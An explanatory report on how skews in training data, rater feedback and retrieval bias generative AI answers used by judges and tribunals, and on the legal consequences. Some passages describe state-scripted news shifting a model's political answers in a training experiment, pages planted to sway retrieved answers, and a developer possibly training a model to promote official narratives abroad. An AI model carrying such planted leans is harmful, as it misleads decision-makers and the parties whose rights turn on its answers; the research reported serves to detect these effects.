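# Training-data bias in generative AI answers used by courts and tribunals

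## What courts use generative AI for, and four kinds of bias in its answers

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images or sound in response to a request. Judges, tribunal members and officials who rule on a person's legal rights or duties (decision-makers) now use it to look up law, summarise files and draft documents. The software learned from its training data, a very large body of existing text and human feedback. This data covers some countries, customs and opinions far better than others, and it contains many false or outdated statements. Training-data bias is the skew that these flaws cause in the software's answers.

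Suppose a tribunal member in Dublin is hearing a benefits dispute and asks a chatbot what unemployment insurance covers, without naming a country. The chatbot replies fluently and confidently that state agencies run the scheme, employers' payroll taxes pay for it, and benefits usually last up to 26 weeks. This is a fair description of the scheme in the United States, but the reply contains no warning that it doesn't apply in Ireland.

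The tribunal member is invented, but models do behave this way. In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) use unemployment insurance to illustrate the problem. They found that US-made models, given no further instructions, answered 29.2% of such questions in English from US law alone. Most of the other replies compared several countries or stayed general, so the Dublin member would probably have got a harmless answer. A model's default jurisdiction is the country whose law it applies when the question names none.

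### How a language model produces an answer

Every chatbot runs on a language model, a system trained on large amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). In pretraining, the first stage of building one, developers run the model over a huge collection of web pages, books and other writing, without labelling each passage as true, current or Irish. After each prediction, the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers to bring the prediction closer to the token that actually came next. After enough rounds, the model has learned grammar, facts, legal phrasing and styles of argument.

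In post-training, the next stage, people and increasingly other models write sample answers and rate competing replies. The developer then adjusts the model again so that it produces more of what the raters prefer. This turns a text predictor into an assistant that answers questions, declines some of them and keeps a certain tone. It is also a second way bias can enter the model, because raters' opinions and where they live can influence their ratings.

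The user's question is the prompt, and the tool's vendor often adds hidden instructions to it. The model then calculates a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, appends it and repeats until the answer is complete. The pick usually involves some chance, so the same question can get a different answer on a second try. In the Dublin example, the prompt contained few clues beyond being in English and including the words "unemployment insurance". If those words mostly appeared near the names of American agencies in the training data, the model is likely to name American agencies.

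UNESCO's draft guidelines for courts (2024) described chatbots as stitching word sequences together "without any reference to meaning". That fits pretraining better than it fits current products, which can work through long arguments. Courts can still take from it that fluency is no evidence that a statement is right or belongs to the right country.

Some tools add retrieval, which means that before the model answers, the tool searches a collection such as the web, a case-law database or the case file, and places the matching passages in the prompt. The model then uses those passages as well as what it learned in training. If the tool had searched Irish sources, the Dublin member might well have got the Irish statute. A search of the open web could have returned the same American pages.

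### The tools on a decision-maker's desk

A court's first worry about public chatbots such as ChatGPT or Gemini is usually confidentiality. The European Commission for the Efficiency of Justice (CEPEJ), a Council of Europe body, warns in its *Guidelines on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Courts* (2025) that text judges enter into unofficial services may be sent to foreign data centres and used to train later models.

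A court can instead license a general tool. In April 2025 the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary (2025) of England and Wales announced that judges had Microsoft's Copilot Chat on their devices as a private tool. That July its administrative office bought 300 licences for Copilot 365 for senior judges with leadership roles, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Courts* (2025). Such a licence governs where the judge's text goes but doesn't change the model's pretraining, so any American default or outdated rule the model learned remains.

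Legal research tools, such as Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research or Lexis+ AI, retrieve material from a legal publisher's own cases and statutes. Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* that this lets vendors reduce the risk of fake cases, but other errors, such as a wrong summary of what a case held, are harder to remove. One judge in their survey described a law clerk who finished a memo and then, out of curiosity, asked an AI tool to write one on the same question. Ten of the eleven cases it cited were fake. The judge did not know which tool the clerk had used, which suggests that people in chambers may not distinguish carefully between these products.

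Some courts build or commission their own tools, which CEPEJ prefers to generic products. But training a tool only on a court's past judgments would not make it neutral. *Artificial intelligence at the bench* (Socol de la Osa and Remolina, 2024) notes that the judges who wrote those judgments may have had leanings too, and that the model's answers can repeat those leanings with no indication that they are there.

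### How far courts have taken them up

The broadest European figure comes from CEPEJ's October 2025 survey of members of its cyberjustice network. The survey covered 43 Council of Europe states and reports 33 respondents, of whom 46% confirmed that courts used generative AI. Of those, 74% named standard products such as Copilot, ChatGPT or the translation tool DeepL, and 52% named customised ones; a respondent could name both. The percentages do not convert into whole numbers out of 33, so the exact count behind them is uncertain. They also show only whether there is some use in a national system, so a country where a few judges use generative AI could count the same as one where thousands do. Respondents mostly mentioned summarising documents and other editorial help. None mentioned using generative AI to produce a numerical estimate of a case's likely outcome.

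The best evidence on individual judges' use of AI comes from the United States. In December 2025, Jaitley and colleagues wrote to a random sample of 502 of the 1,738 federal judges in their study population, and 112 replied. Of these, 61.6% had used at least one of twelve listed AI tools in their work, though only 22.4% did so weekly or daily. More had used Westlaw's AI research tool (38.4%) than ChatGPT (28.6%). Legal research was the most common purpose, at 30.0%, followed by reviewing documents, at 15.5%. Two judges out of 110 said they used AI to make decisions, and five said they used it to inform decisions.

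Those figures are uncertain. The response rate was 22.3%, so judges who are enthusiastic or worried about AI may be over-represented, and only six appeal judges answered. When later asked what they used AI for, 51% of judges said they did not use it in their work, but fifteen of them had already reported using an AI tool at least rarely. Clerks and other staff probably use AI more than judges know. Judges reported that someone else used AI for legal research in 39.8% of chambers, but several admitted they were not sure what their staff did.

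Other American reports provide examples more than measurements. Magistrate Judge Anthony Porcelli of Florida told a conference in March 2026 that he had used an AI tool during a hearing to research a question that had just come up, according to Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* (2026). The National Center for State Courts interviewed only thirteen judges in late 2025. All of them used generative AI, but Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks* describes them as early adopters. They valued it most for administrative work and speeches, and some used it to summarise long filings or to draft.

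Brazil's courts have probably gone furthest in using generative AI. Justen's *Uso de IA pelos Tribunais e Juízes Brasileiros* (2026) reports that around half of the country's judges and court staff had tried it by the time of an official survey in 2024. By December 2025 the National Council of Justice (CNJ), which oversees the courts, had counted 82 generative AI projects in the judiciary and another 17 that combined generation with prediction, according to its *Mapeamento de IA no Poder Judiciário* (2025). Camargo's *IA já está em 59% dos órgãos públicos* (2026) puts AI use at 94% of judicial institutions, but that figure covers AI of every kind, including software that only sorts or predicts, and the same article elsewhere gives 99%. Use among judges has since risen sharply, and only 5.5% of them systematically disclose it, according to Motta's *Uso de IA por juízes dispara, mas falta de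 transparência é lacuna*, which was published on 2 December 2026 and draws on the Council's data.

Caseload explains much of the courts' use of generative AI. Roberto Luiz Corcioli Filho, a judge in São Paulo, told Galf (2026), in *Judiciário vive transição da IA sob entusiasmo, desconfiança e desafios para controle*, that he moved to a civil court only because he was willing to build AI into its enormous volume of repetitive work. He says his team checks everything. Socol de la Osa and Remolina describe how individual judges in Colombia, Mexico, Peru and India began using the technology in individual cases, without any plan.

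There is no worldwide rate of use, and the surveys count different things, but the tasks they report are fairly similar. Finding law, summarizing documents and writing first drafts come up repeatedly, and in each task the model's output determines what the decision-maker sees first.

### Regional, cultural, moral and misinformation bias

The Dublin answer is a case of regional bias, a lean towards the law, institutions or facts of places that the training data represents well. Another would be a model telling an employment judge in Lagos that a firm may dismiss staff "at will", a rule from American employment law. *WildSEEK* (2026), a test of how well models answer everyday requests for information, gives a usable criterion for the American version of this bias. If the question gives no sign of a country, an answer fails when it presents US concepts, such as at-will employment or a $250,000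 deposit guarantee, as though they applied everywhere. It passes if it states prominently that they are American or prompts the user to check local rules. Regional bias can also affect an answer that is labelled as local law. According to UK Human Rights Blog's *The latest judicial guidance on AI* (2025), official guidance warns judges in England and Wales that an answer may not give the law there even when it claims to.

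Cultural bias means treating one society's customs, meanings or expectations as the norm. A model summarising an immigration file might list the lack of a wedding certificate as a sign that the marriage is not genuine, although the couple's community marries by ceremony alone. The model may state the law correctly and still misinterpret the evidence because it overlooks the couple's customs.

Moral bias is a tendency to favour some value judgments over others on matters where reasonable people or legal systems differ. Where the law leaves a judge free to weigh punishment against rehabilitation, a model might favour rehabilitation in nearly every draft it writes, whatever the offence. Some judges might agree with that approach, but the law gives the choice to the judge, and drafts that consistently favour one side begin to determine the outcome across the whole court.

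Misinformation bias occurs when a tool repeats false, outdated or planted claims from its training data or from pages it retrieved. For instance, a model might give the time limit for a legal claim as six years because that figure appears on thousands of old web pages, although the legislature has since cut it to three.

These kinds of bias overlap. A model that always defends a parent's freedom to disinherit a child is biased towards both English-speaking legal traditions and a particular view of family duty. The kinds are still worth distinguishing because the remedies differ. A court can check a statute book to find out whether a rule is foreign or repealed, but it may need a witness or an interpreter to spot a misread custom, and no reference work settles how much weight mercy deserves.

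### Bias, hallucination and random error

Lawyers mostly know generative AI for hallucination, which is a different fault from bias. A hallucination is a statement that the model produces without support in its sources or in fact, such as an invented case. CEPEJ separates two forms. The output can contradict the text the model was given, as when a summary reverses a witness's evidence, or it can add false material that has no source.

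Bias is error that tends in the same direction across many answers. Suppose that the time limit for an appeal is 30 days and a clerk asks a model for the limit ten times, in a new conversation each time. If the answers scatter between 21 and 40 days, the error is random. If all ten are 60 days, because that is the limit in a larger country whose law dominates the training data, the error is bias. Repeating the question exposes random error but makes a biased answer look more reliable, because the answers agree. In Wang and Suresh's test, when US-made models with no added instructions answered a question in English using a single country's law, they chose US law 95.9% of the time.

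An answer can be both biased and hallucinated, for example when a model fills a gap with an invented case from an American court. But a biased answer can also be true in every sentence, as the Dublin one was. A clerk who looks up every citation will catch the invented case but won't detect a biased selection of real authorities. In misinformation bias, unlike hallucination, the model repeats a false claim that somebody published, so a search for its source will turn up one or more pages that appear to confirm it.

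## How skew in the training text reaches the answer

When a model answers as if American law applied, the cause is usually many small decisions about which text to collect, which to discard and which replies to reward. Few of those decisions had anything to do with law. Researchers can now trace much of the path from text to answer, at least in models whose developers publish their training data.

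### What developers collect

Most pretraining text comes from the web, much of it through Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2026) puts English at roughly 50–60% of web content, but at about 93% of the training text of GPT-3 (2020) and about 90% for Llama 2 and Claude 2 (both 2023). Llama 3 (2024) was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, of which only about 8% were text in languages other than English, according to figures cited by Wang and Suresh.

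The language of a dataset doesn't reliably show which country it comes from. In *AtlasNLP* (2026), a catalogue of the datasets that language researchers use, China accounts for 89.2% of the Chinese-language records. But English is used in so many countries that *AtlasNLP* does not assign an English dataset to any of them on language alone. If a developer reports that 90% of its training text is English, readers still can't tell whether Irish law makes up a hundredth of the collection or a millionth.

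Spelling gives a rough idea of how much training text is American. Nayeem and Rafiei compiled 1,813 pairs of matching American and British forms, such as words ending in "-ize" and "-ise", and counted them in six open pretraining collections. The American share ranged from 73% in Wikipedia to 87% in a collection of books. On a broader measure that also included grammar and phrasing, it was between 72% and 80%. British forms are also the convention in the courts and schools of India, Nigeria, Australia and New Zealand, so the remaining quarter or so is spread across many legal systems. The measure is indirect, since an American website can explain English law and an Indian lawyer can use American spelling.

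A decision-maker would most want a model to have learned from court judgments, but access to them varies by country. In the United States, judges' opinions carry no copyright, so copyright does not stop a developer from copying them in bulk. The United Kingdom's National Archives lets anyone read judgments on its Find Case Law site, download them one at a time and use them in commercial products. But it requires a separate licence for computational analysis, which includes searching the judgments in bulk or training AI on them (*When you need permission*).

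Applying for that licence is free. The National Archives had granted 34 ordinary licences and 6 research licences and turned down only one application, according to its freedom of information reply *Find case law licenses*. The licence holders named in the reply are mostly start-ups, universities, individual lawyers and legal publishers such as LexisNexis, and do not include OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Those companies may well have British judgments from other websites, but a general chatbot has probably learned British case law more from commentary than from judgments. The barrister David Quest KC, who holds a licence, gave as one reason for applying that general models answer legal questions with limited accuracy because they have not learned from the text of judgments.

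Free public access to a legal database does not necessarily include permission to copy it. The Canadian Legal Information Institute (CanLII) runs a free public database of judgments and legislation. In November 2024 it sued Caseway, an AI legal assistant, in the Supreme Court of British Columbia, alleging that Caseway had copied 3.5 million records in breach of CanLII's terms of use. Caseway's founder replied that CanLII had no concrete knowledge of any infringement, according to BetaKit's *Online legal database CanLII sues Caseway AI for copyright infringement*. The company's defence was that its material came from other public sources, according to Stephens in *Copyright, AI and the Legal Profession (Who Blinked?)*. The two sides settled on confidential terms in March 2026, according to So (2026) in *CanLII settles copyright infringement suit with AI legal assistant Caseway AI*. Because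 the case produced no ruling on whether a free legal database can exclude AI developers, a cautious developer has reason to avoid using such databases.

The price of access also affects what gets into the training text. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that traditional publishers of high-quality text are making it harder to access, while governments have long distributed their own messages for free. State-owned news outlets often have no paywall. Training text collected from whatever is free will therefore contain more of what someone wanted to spread.

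### What developers filter out

Developers then remove duplicates, spam, text in unwanted languages and pages that an automatic quality filter scores poorly. Such a filter could easily discard a small country's tribunal decisions because they are badly formatted or repeat the same paragraphs. It could also, in principle, remove a skew from the training text.

The available evidence suggests that the usual choices of training text make little difference to social stereotypes. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) uses the CrowS-Pairs test to compare models trained on different open text collections. The test presents pairs of nearly identical sentences and counts how often the model gives the more stereotyped one the higher probability, so 50% would mean no preference. Across seven collections the scores ran from 56.2% to 59.2%, each with a margin of error of about 2.4 points. Removing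 the discussion site Reddit from one collection changed its score from 56.2% to 56.3%. The test covers only stereotypes about groups of people, so a filter that deleted every New Zealand legal site could leave the score unchanged and still ruin the model's knowledge of New Zealand law.

Political lean seems about as hard to filter out. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled documents from the training collections of three open models and classified each as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. The Allen Institute for AI trained one of these models, OLMo 3, first on a broad web collection and then on a smaller, more heavily filtered one. The first held 1.77 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one, and the second held 1.66. Across the study's four pretraining collections, Ceron and colleagues found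 that curation could change how strongly a collection leaned on some issues, but not the direction.

Some filtering happens before any developer is involved. Where a government censors criticism, the critical pages never reach the web archive, so developers cannot restore them by cleaning the data.

### How frequency becomes a default

An invented example shows how a larger share of the text turns into a default. Suppose that 90% of the passages relevant to a question about unfair dismissal are American, 8% are British and 2% come from New Zealand. If the question contains no clue to the country, let each country's law start with a weight equal to its share. Each clue then multiplies a country's weight by how likely that clue is in that country's passages, and dividing by the total brings the weights back to 100%. This is Bayes' rule:

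weight of a country = (share × likelihood of the clue) ÷ (sum of the same product over all countries)

If the question includes the word "tribunal", and that word is ten times more likely in British and New Zealand passages than in American ones, the products are 90 × 1 = 90 for American law, 8 × 10 = 80 for British law and 2 × 10 = 20 for New Zealand law. American law still comes first, with 90 of the total 190, or 47%, even though the word points away from the United States. If the question instead names New Zealand, and that name is a thousand times more likely in New Zealand passages than in the others, the products are 90, 8 and 2,000, and New Zealand's weight rises to about 95%.

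| Clue in the question (invented figures) | United States | United Kingdom | New Zealand |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 8% | 2% |
| "tribunal" | 47% | 42% | 11% |
| "New Zealand" | 4% | under 1% | 95% |
| Both | under 1% | under 1% | 99% |

Turning weights into an answer can exaggerate the leading option's advantage. If the software always picks the likeliest option, the "tribunal" question gets American law every time, even though American law has less than half the weight. A setting called temperature controls how much chance affects the choice. At a temperature of 0.1, the value Wang and Suresh used, the software in effect raises each weight to the tenth power before rescaling. If the country is chosen in a single pick, 47% against 42% becomes 76% against 24%, and New Zealand's share falls almost to zero. Instructing a model to give only one answer can have a similar effect. When Wang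 and Suresh did this with US-made models, the share of English questions answered from US law rose from 29.2% to 69.6%.

Real models are more complicated than this example. Training adjusts billions of shared numbers rather than keeping a tally of passages by country, so British employment cases may also improve a model's answers about New Zealand, whose law has English roots. Clues also interact, whereas the "both" row multiplies them. The example leaves out post-training, retrieval, and the model's ability to compare several countries or ask which one the user means. Most importantly, a weight of 95% only determines which country the answer is about, and the model may have learned that country's rule badly or not at all.

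Nayeem and Rafiei measured the equivalent of these weights in real models. They compared the probabilities that ten versions of open models gave to pairs of sentences differing only in an American or British form. For every version, the British sentence was less predictable, even when both sentences had the same number of tokens. They then asked ten models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for 50-word answers to encyclopaedic questions that contained none of the paired words. Their classifier labelled between 69% and 79% of each model's answers as American English.

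Asking for British English brought seven of the models down to between 42% and 51%, but the other three stayed at 66% or more. One of those three, StableLM 2, is British, but its tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens, divides all the tested words exactly as GPT-4's does, so a locally made model can contain foreign components. The test covered wording, not law, and most of the models are now old. Even so, the results fit the invented example, in which naming a country shifts the default a long way but does not always remove it.

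### Why models learn rare facts badly

Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, many times for a rule that appears on thousands of pages but only a few times for one that appears on three. The same parameters also encode similar rules that appear far more often. When a question depends on the rare rule, the model therefore tends to produce an answer typical of those similar rules, with a plausible section number and the wrong content.

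Kandpal and colleagues described this in 2023 as a difficulty with "long-tail knowledge". According to *Place Matters* (Curran, Sporne and colleagues, 2025), Kandpal's team found more hallucination about things that appear less often in training data. Curran's team looked for signs of the same effect in legislation. In late 2024 they gave models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google 100 everyday legal problems, each set in turn in different cities. The models had to name a law and summarise it, and lawyers checked each summary against the law's text.

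The Sydney answers involve both federal and state law. The models cited the Fair Work Act, which covers all of Australia, 33 times and got it wrong 39% of the time. They cited the Residential Tenancies Act of New South Wales 32 times and got it wrong every time. National law presumably appears on many more web pages than one state's tenancy rules.

Another possible explanation is that tenancy law is harder to cite, since housing questions had the highest error rate in all three cities that Curran and colleagues tested. The count also included small slips, such as a reference to the wrong subsection. But the gap between housing and employment errors was only 12 percentage points in Los Angeles and 13 in London, against 37 in Sydney, and difficulty alone probably doesn't explain Sydney's larger gap. Curran and colleagues could not check the frequencies in the training data, because the companies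 keep that data private. Newer models will probably learn more rare rules, but they will still learn a small jurisdiction's law less well than a large one's.

### What raters and written principles change

Post-training uses much less data than pretraining, and the early worry was about who supplies it. In 2024 Ryan, Held and Yang argued that post-training can narrow the range of the world's views in a model's answers. As Wang and Suresh summarise the argument, the risk arises when mostly American raters and product teams write, select and label the examples.

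More recently, Nayeem and Rafiei searched 21 public post-training datasets for their British and American word pairs and found 28.9 million matches, 76% of them American. In examples that teach a model which of two replies is safer, the American share was 87%. They also compared five models before and after post-training, and the penalty for British forms was larger afterwards in all five. They don't treat this as proof that post-training caused the increase, which would take a controlled experiment to show.

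Ceron and colleagues found a comparable pattern in political content. About 2.5% of OLMo 3's post-training documents leaned left or right, compared with an average of 5.4% in pretraining collections, but the split between left and right was more uneven. The example answers that developers wanted OLMo 3 to imitate contained 6.3 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one, while the ratio in the pretraining collections never exceeded 2.6.

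Before post-training, OLMo 3 already took the same side on each issue as the finished model. Post-training mostly made those positions firmer. The comparison is imperfect because a model straight out of pretraining follows instructions poorly and answers erratically, and because OLMo 3 was the only model in the study with public data for every stage.

Developers can also change a model's lean on purpose. Waight and colleagues mention that xAI acknowledged a change to its chatbot Grok that had steered it towards a particular political topic. Google suspended Gemini's ability to generate images of people after users publicised historically inaccurate and sometimes offensive ones.

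Some developers write down principles and have a model grade replies against them, which replaces part of the raters' work. The effect on skew depends on how the principles are worded. Telling the model to name the country whose law it is applying would weaken a regional default. But a principle of respecting individual choice could produce the lean towards a parent's freedom to disinherit a child, even though it sounds neutral. Raters can also strengthen or weaken a skew. For example, they may have rewarded the caution behind the many comparative or general replies in Wang and Suresh's test.

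### How retrieval adds the skew of the search

With retrieval, the model no longer has to rely on what it learned about a rare statute in training. The answer then depends heavily on which passages the search returns, usually only a few.

Suppose a tool draws five passages at random from the invented collection, which is 90% American, 8% British and 2% New Zealand text. The chance that all five are American is 0.9 to the fifth power, or 59%. The chance that none comes from New Zealand is 0.98 to the fifth power, or 90%. In that case the model is given no New Zealand passages when it answers, although they had at least a small influence during pretraining.

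A search engine that takes account of the user's location will do better than random selection, and one that favours popular pages may do worse. In many products the model writes the search query, so it can introduce an American default before the search begins, for instance by searching for "wrongful termination" when the user asked about unfair dismissal. Paywalls may also put a commercial publisher's up-to-date commentary out of reach, while an old free summary, or a page that somebody planted to influence answers, comes up first.

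A tool that answers from a closed collection avoids much of the skew of the open web. Blue J, a tax research company that holds a National Archives licence, says its tool answers from a curated database that includes legislation and guidance from the British tax authority. The answers then depend more on which courts the publisher covers, how far back its collection goes and how quickly it removes repealed law.

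### Studies that trace a lean to documents

A link between training text and answers is hard to demonstrate, partly because the companies behind the main commercial chatbots disclose little about their training data. Researchers therefore work mostly with open models.

Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues (2025), in *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, put questions from an earlier survey to eight models, 30 times each. The survey had asked Americans whether they agreed with the Supreme Court in 32 cases on subjects such as abortion, voting rights and the death penalty. Xu and colleagues then searched five open training collections for documents about each case and had a language model score how far each document supported the ruling.

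Two OLMo models were trained on one of those collections, Dolma. Their answers correlated with Dolma's documents at 0.57 and 0.63, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match, but did not correlate significantly with public opinion. Most of the other models, including GPT-4o, also correlated with Dolma, which weakens the evidence that the training text shaped the answers. The open collections lean in similar directions, so a match with one of them doesn't show which text a model learned from.

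Ceron and colleagues ran a broader study, using 239 policy statements from voting-advice websites in seven European countries. They collected 2,160 answers to each statement from every model, then compared the models' positions on eight policy issues with those in their training documents. The average correlation was 0.88, but for Pythia, one of the three model families, it was 0.66 and not statistically significant. Eight issues is a small sample, and language models classified the documents, so a lean they share with the tested models could inflate the correlation. Ceron and colleagues say the result does not show that changing the training data would change the answers.

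A different method is to start from the answer and search for its phrases in the training data. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) did this with OLMo 2's answers to moral questions. For answers in English, 96.4% of the matching documents came from pretraining and 2.8% from post-training. This fits the view that a model's moral leanings mostly begin in pretraining, but pretraining text is so much more plentiful that it would supply most matches anyway. Answers in other languages drew more on the later stages.

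Waight and colleagues come closest to showing causation, because they changed the training data themselves. They first searched CulturaX, an open training collection with 189 million Chinese documents, for long passages that overlapped with about 730,000 Chinese news articles the state had scripted or selected. More than 3.1 million documents (1.64%) matched, about 41 times as many as came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share was 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a filter that blocked official websites would have missed most of them.

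In one experiment, researchers gave Llama 2, an open model with little Chinese in its training data, additional pretraining on one of three sets of text: scripted news, other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates, or ordinary Chinese web pages. After 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. The other two sets had weaker effects. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it is, but after training on 64,000 scripted articles, the model answered that China is a democratic country.

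This shows that such text can change a model's answers. How much it changed any commercial model is less certain, because articles of a single kind probably have more influence when they are concentrated late in training than when they are scattered through trillions of tokens.

Commercial models behave as expected from the experiment. Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 political questions about China in Chinese and in English, and assistants compared the two answers in one language without knowing which was which. They judged the answer to the Chinese-language question more favourable to the government 75% of the time. On questions that were not about China, they chose each answer about equally often. Messing, a co-author, later reran the main tests on current models and still found a difference between Chinese and English. Across 38 countries, answers in the local language were more favourable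 to the government, compared with answers in English, where the press was less free (a correlation of −0.89). An asylum tribunal could thus get a milder picture of conditions in a country by asking in that country's language.

### Why tests of a finished product cannot identify the cause

Most evidence about the products courts use comes from external audits, in which testers question a product and record its answers. These audits can show that the answers are skewed, but finding the source of the skew is much harder. Wang and Suresh state that their audit cannot separate the effects of pretraining data, human feedback, translation and hidden localisation by the vendor.

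A chatbot might answer a question about unemployment insurance from US law when asked in English and from Chinese law when asked in Chinese. The pretraining text in each language may mostly discuss one country, or raters may have preferred local answers. The Chinese translation may happen to use the official name of a Chinese scheme, which would make it a clearer question than the English one. Or the vendor may have instructed the chatbot to answer for the user's likely location. An auditor would see the same answers whichever of these was the cause.

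Three of the seven models Wang and Suresh tested ran on the researchers' own computers, where instructions on a vendor's server could not affect them, and those three showed the same pattern as the rest. Hidden server instructions are therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, although the other three causes remain possible.

Predictions of a model's bias based on its training text can also be wrong. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, in a test on Taiwan's sovereignty, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek leaned more towards Beijing's position in English than in Chinese. If the mix of training text alone caused this lean, one would expect it to be at least as strong in Chinese, where text from mainland China dominates. The paper raises the possibility that the developer deliberately trained the model to promote official narratives to foreign readers,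 but it calls this speculative and could not rule out other causes. Messing found a newer DeepSeek model strongly favourable to China in both languages, so the stronger lean in English may be limited to one version or one set of questions.

The cause of the skew matters most when a court wants it fixed. A vendor can delete a hidden instruction in minutes, but skew from pretraining is much harder to remove. Waight and colleagues cite research suggesting that developers cannot easily undo the influence of particular training text without damaging the model. The vendor may instead add an instruction, such as "answer under Irish law". This may correct the answers the court complained about but leave the same skew in answers to questions nobody has tested.

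## Why a skewed answer matters in a legal decision

A skewed answer causes legal harm when part of it ends up in the decision. If the judge notices an American rule in the answer and deletes it, it does no harm. The losing party's options depend on which part was used, because applying a foreign rule, misjudging a witness and copying someone else's reasons breach different legal duties, and some breaches are much easier to prove than others.

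### The wrong law and the wrong facts

In 2024 a Spanish lawyer filed a court document that cited Colombia's Penal Code instead of Spain's. Stolper (2026), in *Judicial Impartiality and Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Article 6*, explains that the text came from ChatGPT and that the provision was real, so a search would have found it. A judge who copied it into a judgment would have made an error of law, which an appeal court can normally correct.

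In Quebec, a court cannot annul an arbitrator's award merely because the arbitrator got the law wrong, as Justice Martin Sheehan of the Cour supérieure du Québec explained in *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) c. Santé Québec* (2026). The exception is a result that conflicts with fundamental principles of public order. If a chatbot gave a Quebec arbitrator Ontario's usual two-year limit for bringing a claim, when Quebec's is three years, the arbitrator could reject a valid claim as too late. The claimant might then have no way to overturn the decision.

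Decision-makers must also base their findings of fact on evidence, but a model's answer can rest on a general belief instead. For example, a model summarising an assault complaint might add that waiting eight months to report is unusual for a genuine victim. Nothing in the file supports that remark, which repeats a belief common in the training text. A Canadian appeal court can correct an obvious and decisive factual error, but it may not recognise the remark as one once the decision-maker has included it in a long assessment of credibility.

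A model's wrong assumption about local conditions can distort how a court weighs evidence. At a robbery trial in Esquel, Argentina, the evidence included the accused's physical resemblance to a man on security footage. According to the first appeal ruling in the case, Cámara en lo Penal de Esquel's *Provincia del Chubut c/ P.R.A* (2025), defence counsel replied that such features would stand out in Denmark, but that 43% of people in Esquel were direct descendants of the Mapuche, an Indigenous people. A model trained mostly on data from places where those features are rare could overstate what the resemblance proves.

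### Impartiality and equal treatment

Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights gives people the right to an independent and impartial tribunal. The European Court of Human Rights applies a subjective test of impartiality, which concerns the judge's personal convictions in the case, and an objective test, which is whether there are legitimate doubts about the judge's impartiality. Common-law courts similarly distinguish actual from apparent bias. *Judicial AI and the Irreparable Bias Problem* (Mazaraki and Honcharuk, 2025) describes apparent bias as requiring only that a fair-minded and informed observer see a real possibility that the judge is not impartial.

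Stolper argues that a judge who copies a model's biased recommendation may fail the subjective test, but the objective test seems to fit better because a judge who doesn't know about the bias has not prejudged anything. Suppose a published audit shows that a tool rates the same witness statement as less reliable when the witness has a foreign name, and an immigration judge keeps using the tool to summarise evidence. A claimant could then point to the audit without proving that the judge is hostile to foreigners. But the cases behind these tests concern human judges' own opinions and connections, so applying the tests to software is still only an argument.

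Public opinion makes it harder for courts that use AI to appear fair. Socol de la Osa and Remolina quote US Chief Justice John Roberts, who wrote in 2023 that studies showed a "human-AI fairness gap", with people considering human decisions fairer than a machine's despite human flaws.

Stolper expects fewer difficulties when a tool does the work of a court officer, finding law or drafting simple orders, than when it recommends how to decide the case. This may understate the risk from research tools, because a one-sided selection of authorities can determine the outcome even when the tool makes no recommendation.

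Article 14 of the Convention prohibits discrimination in the enjoyment of its other rights, on grounds such as sex, race, language or national origin. A litigant can therefore combine it with the right to a fair hearing under Article 6. In common-law systems the corresponding principle is equality before the law, and the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Principles for responsible and fair use of AI in courts and tribunals* treats bias from training data as a threat to that principle.

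Suppose two tenants give the same excuse for late rent, one in fluent English and the other in the English of a recent migrant. In the model's summary, the first tenant "explained" the delay and the second "claimed" to have a reason. If the judge then believes only the first, similar facts have led to different outcomes, which Mazaraki and Honcharuk call disparate treatment. They use "disparate impact" for a tool that makes more errors about one group or burdens it more heavily. Either can happen without intent. The legal test is whether the difference is relevant and proportionate, but the second tenant will struggle to show any difference because the proof is in the first tenant's file.

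### Hearing the parties and giving reasons

The common-law duty of procedural fairness requires that each party have the chance "to answer, by evidence and argument, the case put against it" (quoted by the Victorian Law Reform Commission). Article 6 provides similar protection. Suppose a judge in a building dispute privately asks a chatbot how long a flat roof should last, gets the answer "15 years" and relies on it. The roofer might have shown that this figure comes from a much hotter country. Judges should show such answers to the parties, who often know the local facts that would expose a skewed answer and are the people most likely to correct it.

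Decision-makers must usually give reasons as well, and those reasons must be their own. Sheehan drew on earlier Canadian rulings to explain why. In one, Quebec's Court of Appeal observed that decision-makers often discover a first impression was wrong when they try to justify it in writing. A language model removes that check, because it can write fluent reasons for whichever result the prompt requests.

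For example, a licensing officer inclined to refuse a street trader's application might ask a model for reasons to refuse. The model returns three polished paragraphs about public order. If the officer had tried to write them unaided, the officer might have noticed that there was no evidence of disorder. And if the model tends to put order above people's livelihoods, that moral bias appears in the decision as the officer's own judgment.

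Sheehan accepted that arbitrators may still use researchers, clerks, translation aids and notes from the parties' lawyers, provided that they remain responsible for writing the reasons and nobody takes over that task. *You Couldn’t Make it Up*, a commentary on the ruling from Administrative Law Matters, is more optimistic. It suggests that AI could help officials give clearer and better-justified reasons than they would alone, but also notes a risk that lazy officials will use it to make the decision.

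### How a shared tool repeats one error

When judges share a skewed tool, it can lead them all to make the same mistake, whereas judges working alone make different ones. Suppose a court hears 40 disputes over unpaid rent in which the tenant paid part of the rent in cash. Judges working alone get 10 of them wrong, crediting the tenant with too little in six cases and too much in four. The court then gives every judge the same tool, which counts only bank payments because it was trained mostly on text about places where tenants pay by bank transfer. If the judges accept its figures, they get all 40 cases wrong, each time against the tenant.

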